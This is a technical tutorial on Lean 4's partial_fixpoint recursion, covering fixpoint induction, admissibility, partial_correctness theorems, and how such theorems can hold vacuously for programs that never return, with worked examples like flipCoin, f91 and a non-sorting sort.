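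Miller's own proof is by ordinary induction on `k`, with `j` written as `i + k`. If `k` is 0, then `p i` holds and one rewrite shows that `find i p` is `i`. For `k + 1`, one rewrite leaves two cases. If `p i` holds, the search stops at once. Otherwise the value is `find (i + 1) p`, and the induction hypothesis applies because `j` is `k` steps from `i + 1`.

If `p` never holds, each rewrite produces another call and never a number. Dorais still used the equation to prove that in this case `find i p` equals `find 0 p` for every `i`. He also proved that `p (find 0 p)` is true exactly when some number satisfies `p`. If no number does, then `find 0 p` doesn't either, whatever its value. He remarked that Lean can now "decide the halting problem". This is harmless because the logical `find` is not an algorithm. James Gallicchio replied that classical logic already lets proofs treat every such question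 as having an answer.

For functions into `Option`, the equation alone proves that `stoppingTime 0` is `none`, but the same claim about `myFn 5 0` needs induction.

### Fixpoint induction

Breitner posted the induction theorem for `myFn` in the thread that Protzenko started. With the branches in the order used here, and a shorter name for the bound function, it is:

```lean
myFn.fixpoint_induct
  (motive : (Int → Int → Option Int) → Prop)
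  (adm : Lean.Order.admissible motive)
  (h : ∀ f, motive f →
    motive (fun a b => if a ≠ 0 then f (a - 2) (b + 1) else some b)) :
  motive myFn
```

The motive is the property to prove, here a property of the whole function rather than of a single result. The function in the last line of `h` is `F f`, where `F` is the functional of the definition, so `h` requires `F f` to have the property whenever `f` does.

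The premise `adm` requires the motive to be admissible, which means that it passes from the members of a chain to the chain's least upper bound. In Lean this amounts to:

```lean
def admissible (P : α → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ c (hc : chain c), (∀ x, c x → P x) → P (csup hc)
```

The premises `h` and `adm` correspond to the two rules that generate the approximations to `myFn`. The first rule applies `F`, and `h` shows that this preserves the property. The second takes the least upper bound of a chain, and `adm` shows that this bound has the property if every member of the chain does. Every approximation therefore has the property, including `myFn` itself.

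`fixpoint_induct` has no separate base case because the definition of `admissible` already includes it. Every member of the empty chain trivially has the property, so an admissible property must also hold for that chain's least upper bound, `⊥`. A comment in Lean's library file points this out and adds that Isabelle excludes the empty chain from its definition and makes `P ⊥` a separate condition. Krauss states the rule in that form, as does Markakis (2025) in *Denotational Semantics*, a Cambridge lecture course that uses the rule's textbook name, Scott induction. Both forms require proving the same things.

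### Two properties that are not admissible

`fixpoint_induct` cannot take a motive that requires a call to return, which rules out total correctness. Its motive must be admissible, and an admissible property must hold of `⊥`. For example, "the call `f 6 0` returns a result" is true of `myFn`, which returns `some 3` there, but false of `⊥`. This property fails to be admissible only because of `⊥`, since if every function in a non-empty chain returns a result at 6 and 0, so does the least upper bound. Proofs that a function returns therefore need another method, such as the unfolding equation with an ordinary induction, which Breitner used for `f91`.

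"The function is undefined somewhere" fails at the other end. It is true of `⊥`, but it can be lost in the limit. This function counts down to 0:

```lean
def toZero (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n = 0 then some 0 else toZero (n - 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

Let `P f` mean that `f n = none` for some `n`. If `f` is undefined at `n`, then applying the functional to `f` gives a function that is undefined at `n + 1`, because on that input it calls `f` on `n`. So the premise `h` holds. Stage `k` of the construction returns 0 on inputs below `k` and `none` from `k` upwards, so every finite stage satisfies `P`. The limit returns 0 on every input, so it does not satisfy `P`.

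Without the premise `adm`, `fixpoint_induct` would prove that `toZero` is undefined on some input. But the unfolding equation and ordinary induction prove that it returns 0 on every input, so the two results would together prove `False`.

This second kind of failure can occur only with infinitely many inputs. The least upper bound of a chain in `Option` is either one of its members or `none`, so any property of a single optional value is admissible if it holds for `none`. Lean's library proves this for all flat orders as `admissible_flatOrder`.

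Other theorems in the library show that combining admissible properties with "and", "or" or "for all" gives another admissible property. Markakis lists the same three, starting from equations and comparisons between continuous functions. Neither list includes "there exists", although it behaves like an "or" with one alternative for each input.

The argument for "or" shows why. Suppose every member of a non-empty chain has property `P` or property `Q`. If members with `P` occur arbitrarily far along the chain, they have the same least upper bound as the whole chain, so that bound has `P`. Otherwise, every member past some point has `Q`, and so does the bound. This argument fails for infinitely many alternatives because each can stop holding at a different point. In `toZero`, the alternative "undefined at `n`" stops being true at stage `n + 1`, so no alternative holds arbitrarily far along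 the chain.

### How partial_correctness follows

A user of `fixpoint_induct` has to prove admissibility every time. For functions into `Option`, Lean avoids this by fixing the form of the property:

```lean
fun f => ∀ a b r, f a b = some r → motive a b r
```

The motive is now a relation between the inputs and a result, and the surrounding formula requires it only for calls that return.

A property of this form is always admissible. Suppose every function in a chain has the property, and the chain's least upper bound returns `some r` on the inputs `a` and `b`. Lean defines the bound separately at each input, and a set containing only `none` has the bound `none`, so some function in the chain already returns `some r` on `a` and `b`. That function has the property, so `motive a b r` holds. If the chain is empty, its bound is `⊥`, which never returns a result, so the property holds.

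Lean's proof uses three library theorems. `Option.admissible_eq_some` covers the implication for one optional value and one possible result, `admissible_pi` extends it to all results `r`, and `admissible_pi_apply` extends it to all inputs. With admissibility proved in advance, only the step remains for the user:

```lean
myFn.partial_correctness
  (motive : Int → Int → Int → Prop)
  (h : ∀ f : Int → Int → Option Int,
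    (∀ a b r, f a b = some r → motive a b r) →
    ∀ a b r,
      (if a ≠ 0 then f (a - 2) (b + 1) else some b) = some r →
      motive a b r)
  (x y s : Int) : myFn x y = some s → motive x y s
```

To prove `h`, the user assumes that every result of a recursive call satisfies the motive and shows that any result of the body does too. The recursive calls in `h` go to an arbitrary function `f`, so the equation for `myFn` and any other known facts about `myFn` don't apply to them. The motive must therefore include every fact about recursive results that the proof needs.

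The rule comes from section 4.1 of Krauss's 2010 paper. He found the general induction rule abstract and inconvenient, mainly because of the admissibility condition, and noticed that the condition holds automatically when the property has the partial correctness form. Chains and fixpoints do not appear in his rule, so people can use it without knowing domain theory.

Krauss then simplified the rule. His example, `trace`, repeatedly applies a fixed function to a number until the result is 0, and collects the even numbers on the way. The raw rule contains the whole body of `trace` in one premise, while his refined rule has separate premises for 0, other even numbers and odd numbers. At 0 there is no recursive call, so the premise only requires the motive to hold for the empty list. The other two premises assume the motive for the recursive result. Lean's `partial_correctness` has the raw form,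 so its users split the body into cases themselves.

The tutorial *Part 2* carries out the same derivation for `Part`, another type of optional values, from Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. Its example function follows the Collatz rule and returns 1 when it reaches 1. The step is easy to prove because the result is either 1 or the result of a recursive call. So every result is 1, although nobody knows whether the function returns on every positive input.

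The partial correctness form is also safe for a more general reason. *Part 1*, the same tutorial's introduction to domain theory, describes a property as observable if it can be detected at some finite stage of a computation. Returning an unacceptable result is observable, so if the limit returns one, an earlier stage did too. A proof that no stage returns an unacceptable result therefore also covers the limit. Returning at all is also observable, but proving termination this way would require every stage to return, and the first stage does not.

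### The flipCoin proof, line by line

Son Ho, who works on Aeneas, posted a small example in Protzenko's thread. It appears here with some variables renamed:

```lean
def flipCoin (tape : Nat → Bool) (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if tape n then some n else flipCoin tape (n + 2)
partial_fixpoint

theorem flipCoin_thm (tape : Nat → Bool) (i : Nat) :
    flipCoin tape 0 = some i → tape i := by
  apply flipCoin.partial_correctness tape (fun _ r => tape r)
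  intro f ih j r
  split
  · intro h; simp_all
  · apply ih
```

The argument `tape` models a tape of random coin flips, where `tape n` is the outcome at position `n`. The program checks every second position, starting at `n`, and returns the first whose outcome is `true`. By the theorem, if a search starting at 0 returns `i`, then `tape i` is true.

The `apply` line passes two arguments to the theorem. The first is the tape. Every recursive call passes it on unchanged, so Lean treats it as a fixed parameter and leaves it out of the motive. The second is the motive, `fun _ r => tape r`, which relates a starting position to a result. The underscore marks the starting position, which this motive does not use. Lean matches the conclusion of `partial_correctness` with the goal by taking 0 as the starting position and `i` as the result. What remains to prove is `h`:

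```lean
∀ f : Nat → Option Nat,
  (∀ j r, f j = some r → tape r) →
  ∀ j r, (if tape j then some j else f (j + 2)) = some r → tape r
```

The `intro` line names the arbitrary function `f`, the assumption `ih` about its results, a starting position `j` and a result `r`. Here `j` can be any position, not just 0, because the step has to work for every call the program might make.

The `split` line creates one goal for each branch of the `if`. In the first branch, `tape j` is true and the goal is `some j = some r → tape r`. Here `intro h` assumes the equation, and `simp_all` derives `j = r` from it and closes the goal using `tape j`. In the second branch, the goal is `f (j + 2) = some r → tape r`, which is the assumption `ih` for the position `j + 2`.

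The proof does not show that the tape has a `true` at an even position. If it has none, the search never returns, and the theorem is still true.

### Choosing a motive

One can also prove that a search from 0 returns an even position, using the motive `fun j r => r % 2 = j % 2`, which relates the result to the starting position. In the first branch the result is `j`, so the two remainders are equal. In the second, adding 2 doesn't change the remainder. Setting the starting position to 0 then gives the claim. The simpler motive `fun _ r => r % 2 = 0` fails in the first branch because nothing in the step makes `j` even. As in ordinary induction, proving a fact about one input often means proving a more general fact about all of them.

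The Lean Language Reference applies the theorem to `List.findIndex` and proves that if the function returns `i`, the list has an element at position `i` and that element satisfies `p`. The body has three cases:

- For an empty list, the body is `none`, so it cannot equal `some r`.
- If the first element satisfies `p`, the result is 0, and that element is at position 0.
- Otherwise the result comes from adding one inside an optional value. If it is `some r`, the recursive call must have returned some `r'` with `r = r' + 1`. The assumption gives a suitable element at position `r'` of the tail, which is position `r' + 1` of the whole list.

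The theorem is especially convenient for nested recursion, as in `f91`. Here the motive is "`r` is 91 if `n ≤ 100`, and `n - 10` otherwise". If `n` is above 100, the body returns `n - 10`. If `n ≤ 100` and the body returns `r`, then the inner call returned some `m` and the outer call `f m` returned `r`. By the assumption, `m` is 91 if `n ≤ 89` and `n + 1` otherwise, so `m` lies between 91 and 101. Applying the assumption again gives `r = 91`, both for `m ≤ 100` and for `m = 101`. The proof needs no measure, but it doesn't show that `f91` returns.

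A motive can also restrict the inputs on which a call returns. This one completes the proof about `myFn 5 0`:

```lean
theorem myFn_even (a b r : Int) :
    myFn a b = some r → a % 2 = 0 := by
  apply myFn.partial_correctness (fun a _ _ => a % 2 = 0)
  intro f ih a b r h
  split at h
  · have := ih _ _ _ h
    omega
  · omega
```

The tactic `omega` proves that 0 is even and that `a` is even if `a - 2` is. If `myFn 5 0` were `some r`, the theorem would imply that 5 is even, so `myFn 5 0` is `none`. The solution that returns 7 for every odd `a` satisfies the unfolding equation, but the theorem doesn't hold for it because it isn't the least solution.

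More generally, let `g` be any solution of the equation for `myFn`, and take the motive `fun a b r => g a b = some r`. The step follows from the equation for `g`. Therefore `g` returns the same result as `myFn` wherever `myFn` returns one, which makes `myFn` the least solution.

### Where Lean generates the theorem

In July 2025, Michael Sammler asked whether a custom monad could have its own `partial_correctness` theorem. Breitner replied that the theorem was hardcoded for `Option` and that he preferred to wait for more use cases before generalising it, to learn which monads and kinds of theorem people needed.

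In January and May 2026, Lean's documentation of the generator still stated that every function in the definition must use the order on `Option`. Even a monad that adds a changing state to `Option` has its own order, so it doesn't meet this condition. The overview in The Lean Language Reference is easy to read more broadly, because it mentions partial correctness theorems for functions in "certain monads" and gives `Option` only as an example.

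Lean still supplies the general theorem, `fixpoint_induct`, for functions with other result types. Breitner calls `partial_correctness` a "thin convenience wrapper" around it, and Son Ho derived a similar theorem by hand for Aeneas's result type. Breitner expects `fixpoint_induct` to be useful mainly to people who define their own chain-complete order, for example to define probability distributions recursively.

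It also allows motives that compare two calls, which `partial_correctness` cannot express directly. One example is "if `f x` returns `r`, `f y` returns `s` and `x ≤ y`, then `r ≤ s`". This motive is admissible because if the least upper bound of a chain returns `r` at `x` and `s` at `y`, then one function in the chain returns `r` at `x` and another returns `s` at `y`. The two functions are comparable, so the larger one returns both results.

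For a mutually recursive group, Lean generates one `partial_correctness` theorem, named after the group's first function. If `ping` and `pong` call each other and `ping` comes first, the theorem is `ping.partial_correctness`. The theorem takes a separate motive for each function and proves the claims together, because a result of `ping` may come from a call to `pong`. The construction treats the group as a tuple of functions, and the library has theorems that carry admissibility from a component to the tuple and combine the separate properties with "and". If any function uses a different order, Lean does not generate the theorem for the group.

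## When does a partial correctness theorem hold only because the program never returns?

A partial correctness theorem is vacuous at every input on which the function returns no value, however strong the specification. The theorem has the same form whether the function fails to return on every input, on all the inputs that anyone cares about, or on only a few of them.

### A function that never returns

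The simplest example increases its argument forever:

```lean
def spin (n : Nat) : Option Nat := spin (n + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

As with `myFn 5 0`, the equation alone is not enough to prove that `spin` returns nothing. But `partial_correctness` gives a short proof if the motive is `False`:

```lean
theorem spin_never (n r : Nat) : spin n = some r → False :=
  spin.partial_correctness (fun _ _ => False)
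    (fun f ih n r h => ih (n + 1) r h) n r
```

With this motive, the assumption `ih` means that the arbitrary function `f` returns no result on any input. With `f` in place of the recursive call, the body of `spin` is `f (n + 1)`, so it returns no result either.

Every specification now follows:

```lean
theorem spin_anything (Q : Nat → Nat → Prop) (n r : Nat) :
    spin n = some r → Q n r :=
  fun h => (spin_never n r h).elim
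```

For example, every result of `spin` is the square of its input, and no result is.

To get from "never `some r`" to `none`, the proof needs the fact that an optional value has no third possibility. Lean's *Init.Data.Option.Lemmas* contains this fact as `Option.eq_none_or_eq_some`:

```lean
theorem spin_none (n : Nat) : spin n = none :=
  match Option.eq_none_or_eq_some (spin n) with
  | .inl h => h
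  | .inr ⟨r, h⟩ => (spin_never n r h).elim
```

So `partial_correctness` can prove both an impressive claim about `spin` and that the claim is vacuous. The motive `False` gives an exact test for whether a function never returns on any input. With this motive, the step assumes that no recursive call returns, which is true only of `⊥`, the function that is `none` everywhere. The step therefore holds exactly if the body returns nothing when every recursive call gives `none`. In that case `⊥` solves the equation, and it is the least solution because it is below every other function. If the step fails, the body returns a result on some input without using the result of any recursive call, and the function returns that result too.

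Many functions pass this test and still never return on some inputs that matter. Suppose the tape in `flipCoin` has `true` at position 1 and `false` everywhere else. A search from position 1 returns at once, so the motive `False` fails, but a search from position 0 visits only even positions and runs forever. The motive `fun n _ => n % 2 = 1` proves this, just as `myFn_even` proved that `myFn` returns only if `a` is even. Such theorems show that the function returns only on certain inputs. Showing that it does return on those inputs takes a separate termination proof.

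If an attempt with such a motive fails, the bound may still be true. Here is a function that returns only on the input 0:

```lean
def detour (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if n = 0 then some 0
  else do
    let m ← detour 0
    if m = 0 then detour n else some 5
partial_fixpoint
```

On any other input, `m` is always 0, so `detour n` calls itself again. But the induction step fails with the motive `fun n _ => n = 0`, because the arbitrary function `f` could return 1 on input 0, and then the body would return 5 on every other input. The motive `fun n r => n = 0 ∧ r = 0` rules that out, so the step can be proved.

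### Removing results keeps the theorem true

Let `g` be less defined than `f`, so that `g` agrees with `f` wherever `g` returns a result. If `f` satisfies a partial correctness specification, so does `g`:

```lean
theorem spec_of_less_defined {α β : Type} {f g : α → Option β}
    {Q : α → β → Prop}
    (hgf : ∀ x r, g x = some r → f x = some r)
    (hf : ∀ x r, f x = some r → Q x r) :
    ∀ x r, g x = some r → Q x r :=
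  fun x r h => hf x r (hgf x r h)
```

Any result of `g` is also a result of `f` on the same input, and all results of `f` satisfy `Q`. The hypothesis `hgf` is the relation `g ⊑ f` written out for functions into `Option`. Writing it out avoids depending on the library behind `⊑`, which The Lean Language Reference describes as a private API that may change without notice.

Total correctness carries over in the opposite direction. If `g` returns a correct result on every input and `g ⊑ f`, then `f` returns the same results. A partial correctness theorem still holds when results are removed but may fail when they are added. The reverse is true of a termination theorem.

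It follows that anyone can take a correct program, make it run forever on a chosen set of inputs, and keep its theorem. The function `stall` does this for any Boolean test:

```lean
def stall (f : Nat → Option Nat) (bad : Nat → Bool) (n : Nat) :
    Option Nat :=
  if bad n then spin n else f n

theorem stall_less (f : Nat → Option Nat) (bad : Nat → Bool)
    (n r : Nat) (h : stall f bad n = some r) : f n = some r := by
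  unfold stall at h
  split at h
  · exact (spin_never n r h).elim
  · exact h
```

If `n` passes the test `bad`, `stall f bad` runs `spin`, which has no result. Otherwise it runs `f`. So `stall f bad` is less defined than `f`, and the general theorem applies. For example, every result of `f91` on an input up to 100 is 91. The same is true of `stall f91 (· == 42)`, even though it runs forever on 42.

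Nobody would write `stall` by accident, but ordinary bugs have the same effect. In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, presented one of the first formal systems for proving facts about programs, and his example was a program that divides by repeated subtraction. As a recursive Lean function, it is:

```lean
def divide (y r q : Nat) : Option (Nat × Nat) :=
  if y ≤ r then divide y (r - y) (q + 1) else some (q, r)
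partial_fixpoint
```

To divide `x` by `y`, the caller starts with `r = x` and `q = 0`. For 7 divided by 2, `r` goes through 7, 5, 3 and 1 while `q` rises from 0 to 3, and the program returns the quotient 3 and the remainder 1. Hoare proved that at the end `x = r + y * q` and `r < y`. His theorem has no precondition, so it also covers division by 0. In that case, each step subtracts 0 from `r`, the condition `0 ≤ r` stays true, and the loop never ends.

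When `y = 0`, the specification requires a remainder below 0, which no natural number can be. If no result can meet the specification, a partial correctness theorem proves that the program doesn't return. So the theorem about `divide` implies that `divide 0 r q` is `none` for all `r` and `q`, although its statement doesn't mention termination. Hoare described his theorem as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

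### A sorting function that sorts nothing

A stronger specification may seem to offer some protection. For sorting, the usual specification is as strong as it can be, because it requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, which leaves only one possible output for each list of numbers. The following function satisfies it:

```lean
def sorted : List Nat → Bool
  | a :: b :: rest => decide (a ≤ b) && sorted (b :: rest)
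  | _ => true

def sort (xs : List Nat) : Option (List Nat) :=
  if sorted xs then some xs else sort xs
partial_fixpoint
```

If the list is already in order, `sort` returns it. If not, `sort` calls itself on the same list. The proof of correctness is short:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs r : List Nat) :
    sort xs = some r → sorted r = true ∧ r.Perm xs := by
  apply sort.partial_correctness xs
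    (fun r => sorted r = true ∧ r.Perm xs)
  intro f ih s h
  split at h
  · next hs =>
    cases h
    exact ⟨hs, List.Perm.refl _⟩
  · exact ih s h
```

`r.Perm xs` means that `r` is a permutation of `xs`. `xs` is a fixed parameter, like the tape in `flipCoin`, so the motive takes only the result, and `f` is an optional list rather than a function. In the first branch, the list passed the test and is a permutation of itself. In the second, the result comes from the recursive call, and the assumption gives both properties.

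Another choice of motive shows what is wrong with the function:

```lean
theorem sort_only_sorted (xs r : List Nat) :
    sort xs = some r → sorted xs = true := by
  apply sort.partial_correctness xs (fun _ => sorted xs = true)
  intro f ih s h
  split at h
  · assumption
  · exact ih s h

theorem sort_two_one : sort [2, 1] = none := by
  cases h : sort [2, 1] with
  | none => rfl
  | some r =>
    have hs := sort_only_sorted _ _ h
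    simp [sorted] at hs
```

By `sort_only_sorted`, the function returns only if its input is already sorted. The list `[2, 1]` isn't sorted, so assuming that `sort [2, 1]` returns a result leads to a contradiction. The unfolding equation doesn't help in this proof, because on `[2, 1]` it reduces to `sort [2, 1] = sort [2, 1]`.

Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 orderings, and `sort` returns only on the sorted one. A few careless tests could miss the problem, because `sort []`, `sort [5]` and `sort [1, 2, 3]` all return the right answer.

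The proof of `sort_correct` is close to the proof for a real sorting program. Consider a version that rearranges the list before it tries again:

```lean
def sortWith (step : List Nat → List Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    Option (List Nat) :=
  if sorted xs then some xs else sortWith step (step xs)
partial_fixpoint

theorem sortWith_correct (step : List Nat → List Nat)
    (hstep : ∀ xs, (step xs).Perm xs) (xs r : List Nat) :
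    sortWith step xs = some r → sorted r = true ∧ r.Perm xs := by
  apply sortWith.partial_correctness step
    (fun xs r => sorted r = true ∧ r.Perm xs)
  intro f ih xs s h
  split at h
  · next hs =>
    cases h
    exact ⟨hs, List.Perm.refl _⟩
  · have hr := ih _ _ h
    exact ⟨hr.1, hr.2.trans (hstep xs)⟩
```

The theorem needs only one fact about `step`, that it rearranges the list without adding or losing elements. Three different choices meet this condition:

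| What `step` does | Lists on which `sortWith step` returns |
|---|---|
| Leaves the list unchanged | Lists already in order |
| Reverses the list | Lists that are in order forwards or backwards |
| Swaps the first neighbouring pair that is out of order | All lists |

With reversal, `[2, 1]` becomes `[1, 2]` and the function returns, but `[2, 1, 3]` becomes `[3, 1, 2]`, then `[2, 1, 3]` again, forever. Swapping neighbours always finishes because each swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by one. A termination proof would use this count, but it appears nowhere in `sortWith_correct` because a partial correctness proof only checks that each step preserves the invariant, not that it makes progress.

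The problem spreads to any function that calls `sort`:

```lean
def smallest (xs : List Nat) : Option Nat := do
  let ys ← sort xs
  ys.head?
```

The first element of a sorted list is its smallest, so `sort_correct` implies that every result of `smallest xs` is the smallest element of `xs`. We can prove this without unfolding `sort`. But `smallest [2, 1]` is `none` because bind passes on the `none` from `sort`, so the new theorem is also vacuous on unsorted lists. It is vacuous on `[]` too, but this is harmless, because the program terminates there and returns `none` since an empty list has no smallest element.

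### Three degrees of vacuity

How much a vacuous theorem matters depends on which inputs fail to return and on which inputs the user needs.

| Extent of non-termination | Example | What a user still learns from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| No input returns | `spin` | Nothing about any result |
| No input of interest returns | `sort`, for someone with unsorted lists | Results on sorted lists are right |
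| Some inputs do not return | `divide`, with divisor 0 | Any quotient and remainder that arrive are right |

If the program never returns on any input, the theorem holds for every specification. A single run that returns a result rules this out, but it doesn't rule out the problem with `sort`, which returns only in runs that nobody needs.

Whether the theorem is useful depends on which inputs the user cares about. If they call `sort` only on lists that are already in order, it always returns, and the theorem amounts to total correctness. The theorem is useless for unsorted lists, because `sort` never returns on them. Its statement covers all lists without specifying which ones the user needs, so reading it carefully isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. Running `sort` on one unsorted list would reveal the difference, but only if the user were willing to conclude from a long wait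 that the program is stuck.

The theorem can still be useful if the program fails to return on only some inputs. When `divide` returns 3 remainder 1, the premise is met and the conclusion holds. The theorem doesn't provide a way to know in advance whether a call will return. `divide` returns exactly when `y` isn't 0, but nobody has proved that `stoppingTime`, the Collatz function, returns for every positive input.

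The premise that the call returned can even save work. Krauss gives the example of `occurs`, a function from a unification algorithm that Lukas Bulwahn was formalising in Isabelle. It follows pointers through a term stored in memory to check whether a variable appears in the term. If the pointers form a cycle, the check may run forever. Krauss's correctness property relates the returned truth value to a separate definition of "occurs in". The property needs no condition ruling out cycles, because its premise is that the call returned. A total correctness theorem would need an explicit condition on the memory, and anyone using the theorem would have to prove that condition for each call.

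### When ruling out wrong answers is enough

For some programs, such as compilers, people mainly want to know that the program never returns a wrong answer. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) models a compiler as a function that returns either compiled code or an error. It defines a compiler as verified if, whenever it returns code, that code preserves the behaviour of the source program. A compiler that always reports an error meets this definition, and the paper calls it "verified, although useless". On this view, whether the compiler succeeds on the programs of interest is a question of quality that testing can address. The formal proof ensures that the compiler never silently produces wrong code.

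This division of labour makes sense for a compiler. Wrong code can stay hidden for years and then fail in a way that is hard to trace, but a missing output is obvious to the person waiting for it, who can change the program or use another compiler. Failure in this definition means an explicit error, but the same argument applies to an endless run if someone is waiting and eventually gives up.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes refinement theorems stating that if the compiler produces an assembly program, any behaviour of that program is also a possible behaviour of the source program. A compiler that never produced anything would satisfy these theorems, but a separate totality theorem rules this out by stating that the compiler produces an assembly program for every well-formed source program. The refinement theorems also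 count running forever as a behaviour of the compiled program, alongside halting and two kinds of runtime error, so if the compiled program can run forever, the source program can too. A compiler that turned an always-halting program into an endless loop would therefore violate the refinement theorems, but it would not violate a partial correctness specification for the compiled program.

Hoare defended partial correctness on related grounds, but only for programs that fail to finish because they exceed a limit of the machine, such as its memory or the range of its numbers. A proof that covered those limits would depend on the details of a particular computer, so he thought it was probably better to prove "conditional" correctness and let the machine give a warning when it has to abandon a run. He made an exception for proofs that a program avoids infinite loops, and his argument doesn't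 extend to such loops, since a machine stuck in one gives no warning. Manna and Pnueli (1973), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended his method to prove termination as well.

Partial correctness is not enough for a fire alarm. Suppose a program reads a set of temperature sensors and returns `true` if any reading is above a limit and `false` otherwise. The siren sounds when the result is `true`. A version that runs forever whenever a reading is above the limit is less defined than the correct program, so it satisfies the same partial correctness theorem. It correctly returns `false` when there is no fire, but during a fire it never returns. The siren then stays silent, and the people in the building cannot tell whether the program returned `false` or is still running.

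A timer could partly make up for this by setting off the siren whenever the program takes longer than a second to answer. If the program hangs during a fire, the siren then sounds a second late. Partial correctness is then enough to guarantee that no fire goes unnoticed, as long as the timer and the siren work. It doesn't rule out false alarms, because a program that hangs on normal readings also sets off the siren.

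## What stands for non-termination in each return type, and what does the running program do?

Lean's logic gives every call a value, and for calls that never terminate, the return type determines that value. For `Option` it is `none`, which calls that terminate can also return. When the compiled program makes a call that never terminates, it keeps running instead of producing this value. Lean can therefore prove that a program returns 1 even though the compiled program hangs.

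### The two meanings of none

Suppose a program searches a linked list. `next i` is the node after `i`, or `none` at the end of the list, and `p` tests whether a node is the one we want:

```lean
def search (next : Nat → Option Nat) (p : Nat → Bool) (i : Nat) :
    Option Nat :=
  if p i then some i
  else match next i with
    | none => none
    | some j => search next p j
partial_fixpoint
```

Suppose node 0 leads to node 1, the list ends there, and neither node passes the test. The program checks both nodes and returns `none`, meaning "not found". If node 1 leads back to node 0 instead, the program loops forever. In the logic, `search next p 0` is `none` in both cases.

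This `none` implies that no node reachable from 0 passes the test. If one did, applying the unfolding equation finitely many times would reach the first such node and give `some`. The `none` doesn't imply that the list ends or that the program will ever report anything.

For other functions, `none` has only one of the two meanings. The Lean Language Reference uses `partial_fixpoint` to define `Array.find`, which checks the entries of an array in order and returns `none` if it reaches the end. It always stops, so `none` always means "not found". For `spin`, which increases its argument forever, `none` always means "never returns". Neither the return type nor the `partial_fixpoint` clause shows which meaning applies.

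`partial_correctness` covers only `some` results, so it allows a program to return `none` as well as to run forever. For example, the theorem about `List.findIndex` describes the element at the returned position, so a function that immediately returns `none` for every list also satisfies it.

A second layer of `Option` separates the two meanings:

```lean
def search' (next : Nat → Option Nat) (p : Nat → Bool) (i : Nat) :
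    Option (Option Nat) :=
  if p i then some (some i)
  else match next i with
    | none => some none
    | some j => search' next p j
partial_fixpoint
```

In `search'`, `some none` means "not found", and only an endless search has the value `none`. Lean's `partial_correctness` theorem also covers "not found", because `some none` is a `some` result. The motive can require that whenever a search returns "not found", the list ends and no node on it passes the test. A version that stops too early would fail this specification, but one that hangs would still satisfy it.

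### A caller that hangs

Code that calls one of these functions can inspect the result however it likes:

```lean
def answer (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if (spin n).isNone then 1 else 0

theorem answer_zero : answer 0 = 1 := by
  simp [answer, spin_none]
```

The proof replaces `spin 0` with `none`, for which `isNone` is true, so the result is 1. But the compiled program has to finish running `spin 0` before it can apply `isNone`, so it never returns.

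Compiled code follows the function as the programmer wrote it, as Lean's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* confirms, rather than the least fixpoint. The compiled `spin` is a loop with no exit and contains no instruction that produces `none`.

The program doesn't contradict the theorem, because it never returns a number other than 1. In the thread that Dorais started, James Gallicchio said that compiled Lean is only intended to be partially correct relative to the type theory. So if the program returns a value, that value should match the one in the logic, but the program doesn't have to return.

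Few people would deliberately call `isNone` on an endless computation, but supplying a default value has the same effect and is common in code that calls search functions. For example, `(spin 0).getD 1` means the result of `spin 0`, or 1 if that is `none`. Lean proves that it equals 1, but the compiled version hangs.

Lean's monotonicity check doesn't prevent this, because it only examines how a recursive definition uses its own recursive calls, and `answer` isn't recursive. When Lean processes `answer`, `spin` is already a finished function and `spin 0` is an ordinary optional value. To forbid `isNone` here, Lean would have to track where each optional value came from, and the type `Option Nat` doesn't record that.

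Even inside a recursive body, the check doesn't restrict calls to functions that Lean has already defined:

```lean
def stuck (n : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if (spin n).isNone then some 1 else stuck (n + 1)
partial_fixpoint

theorem stuck_eq (n : Nat) : stuck n = some 1 := by
  rw [stuck]
  simp [spin_none]
```

The tactic treats the condition as constant because it doesn't mention `stuck`. The theorem has the form of a total correctness theorem, since it gives a `some` result for every input, but the compiled `stuck` hangs on all of them.

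A theorem that a function's value is `some r` doesn't always show that the program returns. It does show this if every other function the program calls returns, or if the program passes on any `none` from an endless call, as bind does. Breitner's `f91` meets the first condition because, apart from itself, it calls only comparison and arithmetic.

### The least element in other monads

Many programs need features that `Option` lacks. A monad transformer adds such a feature to an existing monad. `OptionT` adds early exit, `ExceptT` adds errors that carry a message, `ReaderT` adds read-only settings and `StateT` adds a changing state. Lean gives each transformer an order based on the order of the underlying monad. The table shows the results for these transformers when the underlying monad is `Option`, and for `IO`, the type of programs that interact with the outside world.

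| Return type | What it stands for | Never returns | Deliberate failure | Can a proof tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Option α` | – | `none` | `none` | No |
| `OptionT Option α` | `Option (Option α)` | `none` | `some none` | Yes |
| `ExceptT ε Option α` | `Option (Except ε α)` | `none` | `some (.error e)` | Yes |
| `ReaderT ρ Option α` | `ρ → Option α` | `none` for those settings | `none` for those settings | No |
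| `StateT σ Option α` | `σ → Option (α × σ)` | `none` from that starting state | `none` from that starting state | No |
| `IO α` | a result or an error, with a new state | an unspecified error | an error | Not in general |

`OptionT Option Nat` holds the same data as `Option (Option Nat)`, the return type of `search'`. But `OptionT` has its own order instance, so Lean doesn't generate `partial_correctness` for functions that return it. A programmer who wants the theorem can use `Option (Option Nat)` instead. Otherwise they have to use `fixpoint_induct`.

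With `StateT`, the state is lost along with the result. Even if a program changes its state many times before it loops forever, its value in the logic is `none`, which contains no state.

The distinction between failure and non-termination also affects which recursive definitions are monotone. Backtracking programs often use `f a <|> f b`, which tries `f a` and falls back on `f b` if `f a` fails. This expression isn't monotone in `Option`. If `f b` is `some 0`, changing `f a` from `none` to `some 5` changes the whole expression from `some 0` to `some 5`, which isn't more defined than `some 0`. A recursive function into `Option` therefore can't backtrack over its own calls this way.

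In `OptionT Option`, `<|>` runs the fallback only if the first attempt returns `some none`. If the first attempt doesn't terminate, neither does the whole expression, so `<|>` is monotone. The Lean Language Reference doesn't list `<|>` among the operations with monotonicity lemmas, however, so the programmer would have to prove and register one.

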